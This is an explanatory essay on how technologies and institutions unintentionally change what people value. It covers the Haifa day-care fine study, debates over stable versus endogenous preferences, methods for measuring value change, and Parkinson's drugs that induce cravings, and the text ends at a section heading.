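# How technologies and institutions change what people value without meaning to

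## What it means for a technology or an institution to change what people value

Technologies and institutions affect whether people get what they want, and sometimes they also change what people want. A drug can leave a patient with a craving, a benefit rule can change how people regard work, and a social media feed can shift its users' political feelings. These changes are usually side effects, because the designers had another aim. Economists call a preference endogenous when the institution or technology under study has partly produced it. A change in preferences is difficult to show, because a change in prices, information or opportunities can lead to the same behavior.

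### A fine for late parents

The best-known example is a small fine. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind whenever a parent came late. The parents' contract listed the opening hours but no penalty for lateness.

For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres posted a notice saying that anyone ten or more minutes late would pay 10 new Israeli shekels (NIS) per child, about $2.70 at the time. At the time, a babysitter earned NIS 15 to 20 an hour, and the fine for illegal parking was NIS 75. The late fine was added to the monthly bill and went to the owner, not to the teacher who waited. The centres withdrew it without explanation at the start of week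 17, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks. The averages below are in late pickups per centre per week and come from the figures for the individual centres.

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | With the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness climbed for three or four weeks after the announcement, then settled at roughly double the old level. It did not fall when the fine ended. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up, used the same design but recorded each family separately. Lateness again rose under the fine and rose further after it ended, and the largest increases came from families who had often been late before the fine.

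These findings don't establish a general rule about fines. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would work, and they point to American centres that charge steep fees in proportion to the delay and seem to have few late parents. Incentives in general have a mixed record. Sethi notes in *Sam Bowles on Endogenous Preferences* that modest payments for COVID-19 vaccination raised uptake in Sweden, while a randomized trial in the United States found negative effects among people who were already hesitant.

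### What the parents may have learned, or stopped minding

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. In the first, the fine taught parents how the owner would respond to lateness. Before it, they didn't know whether she would tolerate repeated delays or expel the child, so they kept their delays to a level they judged safe. By charging only NIS 10, the owner showed that she was lenient. Parents now had reason to think that a fine was the worst that could happen, and they came late if the extra time was worth more than NIS 10 to them. Withdrawing the fine did not restore their earlier uncertainty.

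In the second explanation, the fine changed how parents saw the teacher's time. Before, they had thought the teacher who waited was being generous and that they should not abuse that patience. The fine turned the wait into a service with a price, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as suits them. To explain the last four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admit that using three norms to explain three facts is not ideal method. A separate experiment gives them some support. People answered questions from an IQ test for a flat fee, and those who were promised an extra NIS 0.10 per correct answer did worse than those who heard nothing about extra money. The economist Samuel Bowles leans towards this second explanation. In a passage quoted in the magazine Reason, he writes that the fine seems to have "undermined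 the parents' sense of ethical obligation".

A little notation shows why the counts cannot settle the matter. Suppose a parent comes late whenever

v > f + pK + θ

Here v is what the extra time is worth to her in shekels, f is the fine, pK is the probability of some harsher sanction multiplied by its cost, and θ is what she would pay to avoid keeping the teacher waiting. Introducing the fine raises f from zero to 10. It also removes pK in the first explanation and θ in the second. If the removed term was worth more than NIS 10, the right-hand side shrinks and more parents come late. When the fine ends, f returns to zero but the removed term does not come back, so lateness should rise a little further. Both explanations therefore fit all three columns of the table.

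Lateness could also spread without parents learning anything about the owner or caring less about the teacher. A teacher who is already waiting for one child loses almost nothing by waiting for a second, so once many parents are late, a parent who cares about her as much as ever has less reason to hurry. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data cannot refute either of the main explanations.

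### Preferences, beliefs, values and constraints

The example shows the difference between constraints, beliefs and preferences, which everyday speech often runs together. Constraints, such as the closing time, the bus timetable and the fine, determine which options a person has and what she must give up for each. A belief is something she takes to be true, for instance that this owner never expels anyone. Her preference is how she ranks the options when her beliefs and the available options are held fixed. Two parents might face the same fine, expect the same reaction from the owner and have equally demanding jobs. If one runs for the bus while the other finishes her email, they differ in preference.

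A value is broader than a preference. It is a general goal or standard, such as security, achievement or consideration for others, that guides preferences across many situations. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular object, group or policy, such as a parent's opinion of the day-care teachers or the fine. Attitudes often mix preference with belief, since a person may dislike a policy only because of what she thinks it does. A social norm is a group's shared rule about acceptable conduct, which people uphold through approval, disapproval or shame. A parent who hurries because the others would frown at her is responding to a constraint, but if she would feel guilty with nobody watching, she has made the norm her own.

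Economists put this compactly by writing a choice as the best available option:

x* = the x in X that maximizes E[u(x; θ)], given beliefs b

X is the set of options open to the person, with their costs. The function u measures how well each option serves her, and E averages over the outcomes she thinks possible, given her beliefs b. θ now stands for all her preferences, including the weight she puts on a teacher's evening. A change in what people value is a change in θ. Changes in X and b can move her choice x* just as far without changing her preferences.

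Such a change is unintended when it was not the purpose of the technology or institution that caused it, even if someone foresaw it. A drug company may know of a side effect and print it on the leaflet, but it does not sell the drug to produce that effect. Advertising campaigns and school lessons in citizenship fall outside the definition because they aim to change θ. The notice at the day-care centres was meant to improve punctuality, so if it also weakened a sense of obligation, that change was unintended.

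### Wanting, endorsing and the mood of the moment

θ describes what moves a person to choose, and she may not stand behind all of it. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, defines preferences as the reasons for behaviour that, together with beliefs and capacities, account for what people do in a given situation. He deliberately includes compulsions, addictions and habits alongside moral commitments. On that definition a gambler who wants to place a bet, and who also wants to be rid of that want, has a preference for betting. She does not endorse it. The same split can occur in milder cases. A parent might notice that she no longer minds keeping the teacher waiting and wish that she did, or she might decide on reflection that the old guilt was foolish and that NIS 10 is fair. Both parents have the same new θ, and only one of them has a complaint about how she came by it. Whether the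 old or the new preferences should then count is a separate question.

A change in what people value also has to last, because value priorities, the relative weight a person gives to different values at a particular moment, shift with the setting. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, describe an experiment in which people could cheat on a test for money. Fewer than a quarter cheated in a brightly lit room and more than half in a slightly dimmer one, although the light didn't affect whether anyone could catch them. It would be odd to say that the lighting had permanently changed how honest these people were. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call preferences that vary with the situation state-dependent, and call them endogenous only when the change lasts. For example, both ate far more pasta after moving to Italy, but that would count as a lasting change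 only if they kept eating it back home in Bogotá and Santa Fe instead of returning to arepas and potatoes.

By that standard, the day-care result is suggestive at most. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes treat an effect that outlasts its incentive as consistent with a lasting change of preferences, but note that other explanations usually remain open. In several experiments they survey, incentives damaged goodwill most among the people who had the most of it. If the fine had weakened a sense of obligation, one might therefore expect the punctual families to have changed most, but in the second Haifa study the habitually late families did. This mildly favours the information explanation, though families who are often late may simply have the most to gain from an extra half hour.

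### Stable tastes or malleable ones

Many economists would have looked for an explanation based on information from the start. Stigler and Becker (1977) give the classic defence of that habit in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"). They propose to treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and to look for differences in prices and incomes whenever behaviour differs. In the notation above, they hold θ fixed for everyone.

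To make this work they redefine what people consume. A household does not get satisfaction from a concert ticket directly. It uses the ticket, its own time and its skills to produce something it cares about, such as the enjoyment of music. Write that enjoyment as

M = M(t, S)

where t is time spent listening and S is a stock of "music capital", which grows with past listening. The larger S is, the more enjoyment an hour yields, so the effective price of enjoyment falls and the listener consumes more of it. Her taste for music, relative to everything else, has not moved. Heroin reverses the sign. Each dose runs down the user's stock of capacity for euphoria, so euphoria gets more expensive to produce. If demand for it responds little to price, she takes more heroin while getting less euphoria.

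Stigler and Becker extend the argument to other supposed changes of taste. Habit saves people the effort of searching for information and deciding afresh. Older people adapt less to a new environment because they have less time to benefit from learning new skills, even if they are no more attached to tradition than the young. Advertising changes what buyers believe, rightly or wrongly, about how much a product will do for them, which works like a price cut. Fashion goods produce social distinction, but people have to keep buying new ones because one person gains distinction largely by reducing someone else's.

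They concede that the thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by its results. They call appeals to changing tastes "a convenient crutch to lean on when the analysis has bogged down". The warning is fair, since a theory that allows a new θ whenever one is needed can explain anything. But the same complaint applies to their own approach. Nobody observes music capital, and an ingenious theorist can redescribe any change in θ as a change in some hidden stock. The proposal is useful where the redescription leads to a prediction that could fail. One such prediction is that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will mostly take money from addicts and hardly reduce their use.

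Bowles argues the opposite case. Markets, firms and other economic institutions determine whom people meet, on what terms and to do which tasks, and he finds five ways in which this can shape preferences:

- Institutions frame choices, so that people treat the same options differently when they meet them in a market.
- Rewards and scope for choice affect people's feelings of competence and self-determination, and with them the motive to do a thing for its own sake.
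- Brief and anonymous dealings make a reputation for trustworthiness less worth having, which affects which norms survive.
- The tasks people perform teach them attitudes that they carry elsewhere.
- Institutions alter who passes values on to whom, for instance by moving children from the family to the school.

He counts a change of preference as real only if it explains behaviour outside the institution that produced it. Some of his evidence is of this kind. The sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues found that men in Japan, Poland and the United States who had more self-direction at work valued it more in their children. They still found an effect of job on personality after allowing for self-directed people choosing self-directed jobs. Robert Karasek followed Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when many jobs were being redesigned, and found that those whose jobs became more passive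 also became more passive in their leisure and in politics. In an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups played a game about contributing to a common fund. For some groups, the rules made full contribution the selfish choice. When everyone later played under the ordinary rules, where selfish players give nothing, people who had started under the special rules gave less than the others, at least where the groups had been free to discuss the game.

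Bowles acknowledges that few of the five effects have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic, and that nobody knew at the time how long traits persist once the institution that formed them is gone. Kranton (2017), in *The Devil is in the Details*, a review of his later book *The Moral Economy*, judges that economics has "(almost) caught up" with the idea that preferences are endogenous. She compares the consequence to Robert Lucas's critique of macroeconomic policy: if a policy changes the people it applies to, analysts cannot forecast its effects by holding everything else equal.

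The dispute can be tested once somebody specifies what to compare. Evidence favours stable tastes if behaviour follows prices, skills and information, and reverts when they do. It favours changed preferences if people who have lived under an institution choose differently from others in a new setting where both groups have the same options and beliefs. In Haifa, a good test would have been whether the late parents also began to keep the piano teacher waiting, who had never charged for lateness and whom they had no new reason to expect to be patient. Suppose instead that the owner had announced that children of persistently late parents would lose their places, and lateness had dropped to its old level. That would have settled little by itself, because a harsh enough threat deters anyone. Such comparisons need suitable research designs and ways of measuring θ.

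### Mechanisms

Clear evidence that a technology or institution changed what people value still leaves open how it did so. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) distinguishes six mechanisms by which technology changes what people believe to be good or right and how they act on those beliefs. What people believe to be good or right may differ from what actually is.

Two of the six concern decisions. First, technology adds options. The mechanical ventilator made it possible to keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, which raised the question of whether doctors may do this to preserve organs for donation. Second, technology changes the downsides of a decision, as effective contraception did for sex outside marriage.

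Technology can also change values through relationships, in three ways. It enables new relationships, with people on the other side of the world or possibly with robots. It changes what people expect of each other in existing relationships. For example, email on phones has created a duty to answer promptly, and some countries have responded with laws against out-of-hours messages from employers. It also shifts the balance of power. American car dealers once relied on customers who knew little about prices and found it hard to leave the showroom. When buyers could compare offers online and hang up the phone, salespeople became more honest.

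The sixth mechanism is perception. Ultrasound images show a foetus as a separate being and a possible patient, and parents who have seen one may think differently about their choices. A single device can work through all six mechanisms. The smartphone lets people record and share what they are doing, makes contact easier, brings distant acquaintances closer, raises the expectation of a quick reply, gives citizens a way to film the police, and encourages people to see an evening out as material for an audience.

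Danaher and Sætra's taxonomy lists possible mechanisms without ranking or testing them. Several begin with a change in X or b rather than θ. Stigler and Becker could accept that cheap contraception changed behaviour by lowering a cost. Preferences have changed only if people also judge the act differently, and would do so even at the old cost.

Four further mechanisms matter for drugs, welfare rules, recommender systems and chatbots. The most direct is action on the brain. A drug that alters the brain's response to reward can create a want without giving the patient any new option, argument or information.

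Repeated exposure can form a habit without any chemical effect. Bowles cites research on mere exposure, which finds that people come to like things they encounter often. He compares acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent, which people seldom set out to do. A person can first choose an item because it is in front of her and later come to look for it.

A new role can change people's values through what it has them do. Bowles retells the psychologist Leon Festinger's example of a factory worker who is promoted to foreman. He now gives orders instead of taking them, which clashes with opinions he formed on the shop floor. Festinger expected him to ease the discomfort by adopting other foremen's opinions fairly quickly. The firm promoted him to help run the factory, so this change in his opinions would be a side effect.

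The last mechanism is selection by a system trained on people's reactions. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting how the user will react. Training adjusts the system towards choices that increase engagement, which is measured by clicks, likes, replies and time spent. If certain sequences of items happen to strengthen users' taste for whatever holds their attention longest, those users react more, and training then favours those sequences. Users' tastes shift in a direction that no engineer chose, and the company's staff, who aimed only to increase engagement, may never notice the change.

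## How a changed preference is measured

Suppose the users of a social media service click on more angry posts than they did a year ago. The recommender system may have strengthened their taste for such posts, or it may just be showing them more. Users may also have learned something that makes them angry, or the calmer ones may have closed their accounts. In surveys, people can also change how they use an answer scale without changing their minds. A researcher who says that preferences changed has to check each of these other explanations separately.

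### New options: shoppers who moved house

Brands that lead sales in one part of the United States often trail in another. Local shoppers may like the leading brand better, or they may buy it because nearby shops stock it, discount it and advertise it. Researchers cannot separate these two causes using sales figures alone.

Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, separated shoppers' preferences from their current surroundings by studying people who had moved between regions. They combined records of the packaged groceries bought by about 38,000 households with a survey of where the shoppers had lived before. Someone who has moved faces the same shelves, prices and advertisements as neighbours who have always lived there. If she still buys differently, the difference must come from something she brought with her.

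When a shopper moves to a new region, her purchases immediately shift about 60% of the way from the old region's buying pattern to the new one's. The remaining 40% of the gap takes more than 20 years to shrink by half, and a trace remains after 50. Suppose a brand has 70% of sales in the old region and 30% in the new one. A newcomer would give it about 46% of her purchases on arrival and still about 38% two decades later. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow conclude that preferences formed by past experience explain 40% of the geographic variation in market shares.

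The comparison assumes that movers started out much like the people they left behind, but people who leave home may have had unusual tastes to begin with. It also doesn't separate tastes from beliefs, since a shopper may stick to her old coffee because she thinks it is fresher. Stigler and Becker could redescribe the whole finding as accumulated experience making the familiar brand more enjoyable. Still, the design rules out present supply as an explanation, which few studies of preferences do.

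### New information

A person who wants lower welfare benefits after a year on a particular feed may care less about poor people, or she may now believe that half of claimants cheat. The most direct way to distinguish these explanations is to ask people about both the belief and the policy, then see whether those who share the belief still want different policies. A stronger test is to give everyone the same facts, such as the official fraud rate, and ask again. If the difference between people who used the feed and people who didn't disappears, information probably explained it.

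If the difference remains, a changed preference becomes more likely, but some people will not have believed the official figure. Others state beliefs they don't quite hold because those beliefs suit their side. Paying people for correct answers reduces this misreporting, at least on questions that have a correct answer.

### Who stayed in the study

An average can change even when no individual has changed. Suppose half of 100 users rate the importance of family life at 8 out of 10 and half at 4, for an average of 6. If 25 of the people who answered 4 stop using the service and leave the study, the average among the remaining 75 is 6.7. An analyst who overlooked the departures would report that the service had made people value family life more.

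Following the same individuals removes the false increase, because it compares each person's later answer with her own earlier one. It does not show how the missing people would have changed. Researchers therefore report how many people left each group and compare the leavers' first answers with everyone else's. They can also recalculate the result assuming the missing people would have answered in whatever way most weakens the finding. Random assignment at the start does not prevent bias from people leaving if the technology itself causes some of them to leave.

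### A different use of the scale

Rating scales have no fixed units. A woman who rates her health "6 out of 10" before a serious illness may give the same number afterwards to a state she would once have called a 3. Health researchers call this response shift, and *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual division into three types. In recalibration, a person's internal standard for the numbers changes. In reconceptualization, her understanding of what she is rating changes, so that "quality of life" no longer means what it once did to her. Reprioritization is a change in how much different parts of her life matter to her.

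In a study of changed values, reprioritization is the change researchers want to measure. Recalibration and reconceptualization interfere with that measurement because they can hide a change in what is rated or make one appear where there was none. Below, "response shift" refers only to these two changes in how a person uses or understands the scale.

The then-test is the usual way to look for a changed preference. After treatment, patients rate their present state and then rate their earlier state again from their current point of view. The method assumes that they apply the same standard to both ratings, so that the difference between them reflects a real change in their state.

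In *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)*, Ring, Höfer and colleagues (2005) studied 117 patients in Dublin and Belfast who had lost all their teeth and were getting new, high-quality dentures. The patients named the five areas of life that mattered most to them, rated how each was going, and divided 100 points among the areas by importance. The ratings, weighted by these points, gave a total score from 0 to 100. Three months later the patients did this again, and then re-rated the original five areas as they had been before the dentures. The nurses told them not to try to remember, but to say how they "now think" things had been going.

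| | Average quality of life (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Before the dentures, rated at the time | 75.0 |
| Three months after | 73.2 |
| Before the dentures, rated again after three months | 69.2 |

In the ordinary comparison, quality of life fell by 1.8 points after patients received dentures, a change well within what chance could produce. Compared with the re-rated starting point, it rose by 4.0 points, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Ring and colleagues conclude that response shift had masked a benefit.

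For example, a patient might rate her quality of life as 5 before treatment and 6 afterwards, but after treatment re-rate her earlier quality of life as 3.

- Ordinary change: 6 − 5 = +1
- Change by the then-test: 6 − 3 = +3
- Estimated response shift: 3 − 5 = −2

If the then-test is right, her standards have risen, and she would now give a 3 to what she once rated a 5. The treatment would then have helped three times as much as the raw scores suggest.

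That reading depends on the 3 being an accurate rating of the past, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. Patients who expect good dentures to help may rate their earlier lives lower to fit that expectation. Every patient had received the dentures by this stage, so there was no untreated group to show whether people downgrade the recent past over any three months. Ring and colleagues acknowledge that if the original rating was the accurate one, their study found no treatment effect.

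Memory is another problem. McPhail and Haines (2010), in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, followed 101 older patients through a stay in a Brisbane hospital, typically of more than five weeks. At discharge the patients rated their present health, re-rated their health at admission, and tried to recall the rating they had given at admission. On a scale from 0 to 100, they had given 63.2 on average but remembered giving 47.5. McPhail and Haines subtracted this error from the then-test result. On a companion score built from questions about daily functioning, the ordinary change and the patients' own view of the change differed by a clinically meaningful amount for 83.2% of patients before the correction and 7.9% after it.

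In the single-patient example, suppose she remembers having answered 4 when she had really answered 5. The correction takes one point off the improvement of 3 and leaves 2. But the correction has a weakness of its own. Written out, it is

corrected change = ordinary change + (remembered answer − re-rated past)

so the corrected and the ordinary change must agree whenever patients give nearly the same number to both backward-looking questions. In Brisbane they did, with averages of 47.5 and 45.7. Poor memory could explain that. So could patients who no longer recalled their answer and filled the gap with their current opinion, in which case the correction removes genuine response shift along with the error. The study shows that the then-test is unreliable in such patients more clearly than it shows what the true change was.

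Interviews also give reason to doubt the then-test. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, asked 24 cancer patients in Amsterdam to think aloud as they answered seven questions before and after radiotherapy, and again for the then-test. A 59-year-old woman rated her current quality of life at 3, comparing it with life before cancer. Minutes later she rated the period before radiotherapy at 7, because it had been so much better than the present. The then-test relies on people keeping the same standard of comparison within one sitting, and she had changed hers. Across the group, standards of comparison differed more often between the two ratings made on the same day (83 times) than between the ratings made before and after treatment (70 times). Only 60 of 162 then-test answers matched the original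 answer in both the period considered and the description of how the patient had been doing.

How much response shift matters in practice depends on the method used to measure it. *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes* (Verdam, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 173 studies. Among the then-test studies with enough data to judge, adjusting for response shift altered at least one conclusion in 79%. The same was true of 29% of the studies using structural equation models, which are used to detect changes in how the answers to several questions relate to one another and do not rely on memory. This gap is what one would expect if the then-test overcorrects, but it isn't proof, because the two sets of studies covered different patients and treatments. Across all methods, adjusting led to a different practical decision, such as whether a treatment was worth its cost,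 in only 8% of the studies that could be judged.

Published counts of response shift need similar care, because a study that runs thirty tests will usually detect it in at least one. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (2023) reports that 130 of 150 studies detected response shift somewhere, but in only 793 of the 4,868 effects they tested.

Researchers can also ask people to rate the same short description of a fictional person before and after the treatment. If the ratings change, people have probably changed how they use the scale. A comparison with a control group cancels out recalibration that happens to everyone, but not recalibration caused by the treatment itself. For example, a feed full of luxury holidays might make users stricter about what counts as a good life.

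### Finding a fair comparison

None of these checks shows that the technology or rule caused the change. To show that, researchers need to estimate what the same people would have valued without it, which they do with a comparison group.

A randomized trial assigns people to groups at random, so the groups should differ only by chance at the start. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. They included people who had already been using each kind of feed, which mattered because switching the algorithm on and switching it off did not have equal and opposite effects.

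The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* notes that the researchers asked X users to stick to their assigned setting, but some participants in any such trial will ignore their assignment. Those who switch probably differ from those who don't, so dropping them would make the groups less alike. Researchers can instead keep everyone in the group to which chance assigned them and compare the groups' averages. The difference, called the intention-to-treat effect, measures the effect of being given a feed and usually understates the effect of using it. If the intention-to-treat effect is 0.08 standard deviations (s.d., a common unit for effect sizes) and assignment changed the feed for 80% of people, the effect on those people is 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.10 s.d., provided that assignment had no effect on the others.

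Governments rarely assign rights by lottery, so researchers studying institutions look for natural experiments, in which a rule or chance event divides people almost at random. Some of these use a cut-off date. If a law grants fathers extra leave for children born from 1 April, parents of children born in late March are a good comparison for parents of children born in early April. Few people can choose the week of a birth, but some can postpone a planned caesarean, so researchers check for an unusual jump in births just after the date. They also repeat the comparison in years without a reform to rule out ordinary seasonal differences. The result applies to families near the cut-off in the first weeks of the new rule. It may miss changes that take hold only once most fathers take leave and neighbours start to expect it.

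Another kind of study compares people whose appeals went to different judges. When people appeal against the refusal of a benefit, the office often gives the case to whichever judge is next in line. Some judges grant more appeals than others, so similar applicants can get different results by luck. Suppose lenient judges grant 30% of appeals and strict ones 10%, and the share of applicants who later say that claiming benefits is acceptable is 2 percentage points higher among those who had a lenient judge. Dividing those 2 points by the 20-point difference in awards gives the estimated effect, which is that receiving the benefit makes a person 10 percentage points more likely to say so. The estimate applies only to borderline applicants, whose result depended on which judge they had. It is wrong if lenient judges also influence people in some other way, for example by treating them more kindly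 in the hearing. Norwegian and Dutch studies of disability benefits use chance differences of this general sort.

Where chance offers nothing, researchers compare the change in the exposed group with the change in an unexposed one:

effect = (after − before, exposed) − (after − before, unexposed)

The day-care study can be read this way. Late pickups rose from 8.0 to 16.4 a week in the centres with the fine and fell from 10.0 to 9.2 in the others, so the estimated effect is 8.4 − (−0.8) = 9.2 late pickups per centre per week. The two groups can start at different levels, but they need to have been heading in the same direction, which nobody can check well with only one or two earlier measurements.

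All four designs establish causes, but they don't show whether a cause acted on preferences, beliefs or options. Even a perfectly randomized trial can therefore leave open whether people's values changed.

### Questionnaires, thermometers and choices

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely used measures of values. In his theory, values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are easy to pursue together, while opposite values, such as achievement and care for others' welfare, tend to conflict. His Portrait Values Questionnaire briefly describes people and asks respondents how similar each one is to them, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", so that respondents don't have to state their values in the abstract. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) includes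 the examples "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" for conformity.

Some people agree with nearly everything, so raw ratings mislead. Analysts usually subtract each person's average rating from her scores, which is called centering. If Ana rates achievement at 5 and averages 5 over all items, her centered score for achievement is 0. Ben rates achievement at 4 but averages 3, so his score is +1, and achievement counts as a higher priority for him than for Ana. Borg and Bardi quote Schwartz's reason for centering, that trade-offs between values are what influence behaviour. However, changing one rating changes all of a person's centered scores. If Ben raises only his achievement rating, his other centered scores fall, and he may look less attached to his family than before although he gave the same answers about it. *Deflecting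 the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), a study of whether chatbots shift value priorities, therefore also reports uncentered averages.

Repeating the questionnaire is also a problem because people remember their answers and may try to be consistent. Rahman and colleagues split the 57-item version into three sets of 19 so that nobody saw the same portrait twice. They first tested the sets on 100 other people, who completed all three. For the four broad groups into which Schwartz divides the circle of values, scores from a single set correlated between 0.88 and 0.97 with scores from the whole questionnaire. The sets would be too short to measure finer distinctions.

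Shorter questionnaires are generally noisier. Schwartz reports that the average reliability of the ten values is 0.57 for the 21-item version and 0.77 for the 57-item version. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how closely the items for one value agree. The European Social Survey uses the short version, and comparing countries with it is risky. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* recounts that earlier analyses could separate only seven values in those data and found no assurance that people with the same values in different countries give the same answers. Differences between national averages may therefore mean little. Response shift is the same problem, but it affects comparisons of one person at two dates rather than of two countries.

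The World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in many countries since 1981, asks more specific questions, such as whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, or how justifiable it is to claim government benefits one isn't entitled to. These questions are closely related to the later cases and allow comparisons over decades. But they measure attitudes, which mix preferences with beliefs. Two men who care equally about fairness may answer the jobs question differently if only one of them thinks women have other sources of income. Answers to a single question also depend on its wording.

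On a feeling thermometer, people rate how warmly they feel towards a group, from 0 to 100 degrees. Researchers measure affective polarization by subtracting a person's rating of the opposing party from the rating of their own. Someone who rates her own party 75 and the opposing party 25 has a gap of 50. If both ratings drop by ten, the gap is still 50. Subtracting therefore removes the effect of a general change in how she uses the scale, but it also hides the change if she has come to like both parties less.

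People lose nothing by answering any of these instruments inaccurately, and they may give the answer they think the researcher wants. When a choice has real stakes, misrepresenting a preference means giving up money or time. A participant might receive ten dollars and decide how much to keep and how much to give to a charity, or decide whether to work an extra hour for pay. Her choice also depends on her finances and her opinion of the charity, so comparing groups' choices measures a difference in preferences only if the groups are similar in those respects. These choices are also usually small and artificial.

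Behaviour after the exposure ends is often the most informative outcome, because the rule or feed can no longer directly cause it. But lessons learned during the exposure can also persist, as they may have in Haifa, so a better test is to measure behaviour after a delay, in a new setting where those lessons are useless.

### How many people a study needs

Effects on values are often small, and small effects need large samples. Two conventions fix the numbers. A 5% test accepts a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. A power of 80% means that the study will detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. For two equal groups, the number of people per group is then about

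n = 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference between the groups in s.d. A rule of thumb in VoxEU's *So you want to run an experiment, now what?* agrees with this: 16 people per group for an effect of 1 s.d., and 64 for half of that.

Detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations requires n = 15.7 / 0.4², or about 98 people per group, which is feasible in a laboratory. Detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations requires n = 15.7 / 0.03², or about 17,400 people per group, so researchers need data from a platform, a national survey or a population register.

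Real studies need more people than the formula suggests. If only 80% of people comply, an effect of 0.4 s.d. shrinks to 0.32 in the intention-to-treat comparison, and each group needs about 153 people instead of 98. Noisy questionnaires also shrink the measured effect. With a reliability of 0.57, a true shift of 0.4 s.d. appears as about 0.3, and each group needs about 170 people. Measuring everyone beforehand offsets part of this increase, because researchers can then adjust for differences that existed from the start.

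Studies with too few participants can miss a real effect or exaggerate it. With 100 people per group, only a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations or more is statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true effect is 0.03 standard deviations, such a study will usually find no significant difference, which isn't evidence that there was no effect. In the rare cases where it does find one, the estimate will be at least nine times too large.

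### A checklist for reading the cases

- Who is the comparison group, and did chance or something close to it decide who was exposed?
- When researchers measured the outcome, did both groups have the same options?
- Could a new belief account for the difference?
- How many people left each group, and were they unusual?
- If the outcome is a rating, might people have changed how they use the scale?
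- Did the change last after the exposure ended, and did it appear anywhere else?
- How large was it in s.d., and could a study of that size have detected it?

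## Parkinson's drugs that create cravings

Some drugs for Parkinson's disease can give patients new cravings for gambling, shopping, food or sex. The drugs don't change prices or teach patients about gambling, so changed options and new information are easier to rule out as explanations here than in the day-care study. It is harder to separate the effect of the drug from that of the disease, and to decide whether a craving the patient hates is a preference at all.

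### Why a drug for movement affects reward

Parkinson's gradually depletes dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another. One standard treatment, levodopa, turns into dopamine in the brain. Dopamine agonists, most commonly pramipexole and ropinirole, instead activate dopamine's receptors directly. Doctors also prescribe agonists for restless legs syndrome and for prolactinoma, a pituitary tumour that releases too much of the hormone prolactin.

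Grall-Bronnec, Victorri-Vigneau and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine Agonists and Impulse Control Disorders*, describe three main dopamine pathways. One runs from the substantia nigra to the striatum and helps control movement. Another, the reward system, runs from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the frontal cortex. The third regulates hormones such as prolactin. A drug taken to treat stiffness acts on all three pathways. Pramipexole and ropinirole bind especially well to the D3 receptor, which is found mainly in the reward system.

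The disease may make this worse. Early Parkinson's damages the upper part of the striatum, which serves movement, more than the lower part, which belongs to the reward system. A dose that restores movement may therefore overstimulate the healthier part. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (2019), a clinical review, calls this the dopamine "overdose" hypothesis. It also reports that untreated patients learn from punishment as well as healthy people do but learn less from reward, and that an agonist reverses this pattern. Learning more from wins than from losses makes gambling riskier for them. Damage to the movement pathway can't be the whole explanation, though, because people who take agonists for restless legs or prolactinoma develop the same cravings.

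### What the cravings are like

Doctors call these conditions impulse control disorders. People with one repeatedly fail to resist an urge to do something that harms them or others. The four main forms in Parkinson's are compulsive gambling, buying, eating and sexual behaviour. Some patients instead sort objects for hours or become absorbed in a hobby.

*Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* opens with "Ms. A", a conscientious woman with no history of serious gambling, whose doctors diagnosed Parkinson's when she was 51. Four to six months after starting pramipexole, she noticed that her occasional casino trips were getting longer and she was spending more than her usual $40. She asked her neurologist, who said the drug could not be responsible. Over the next two years her dose rose from 0.25 to 1 milligram, three times a day. She gambled away $1 million, some of it from the family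 business, and gained 40 pounds.

Despondent and suicidal, she contacted the neurologist again, who this time told her to stop the drug at once. Her urges to gamble and overeat went away within 10 to 14 days. A short trial of ropinirole brought similar behaviour back. She now takes levodopa with another drug and moves less well than before. The business closed, and she filed for bankruptcy.

### How often it happens

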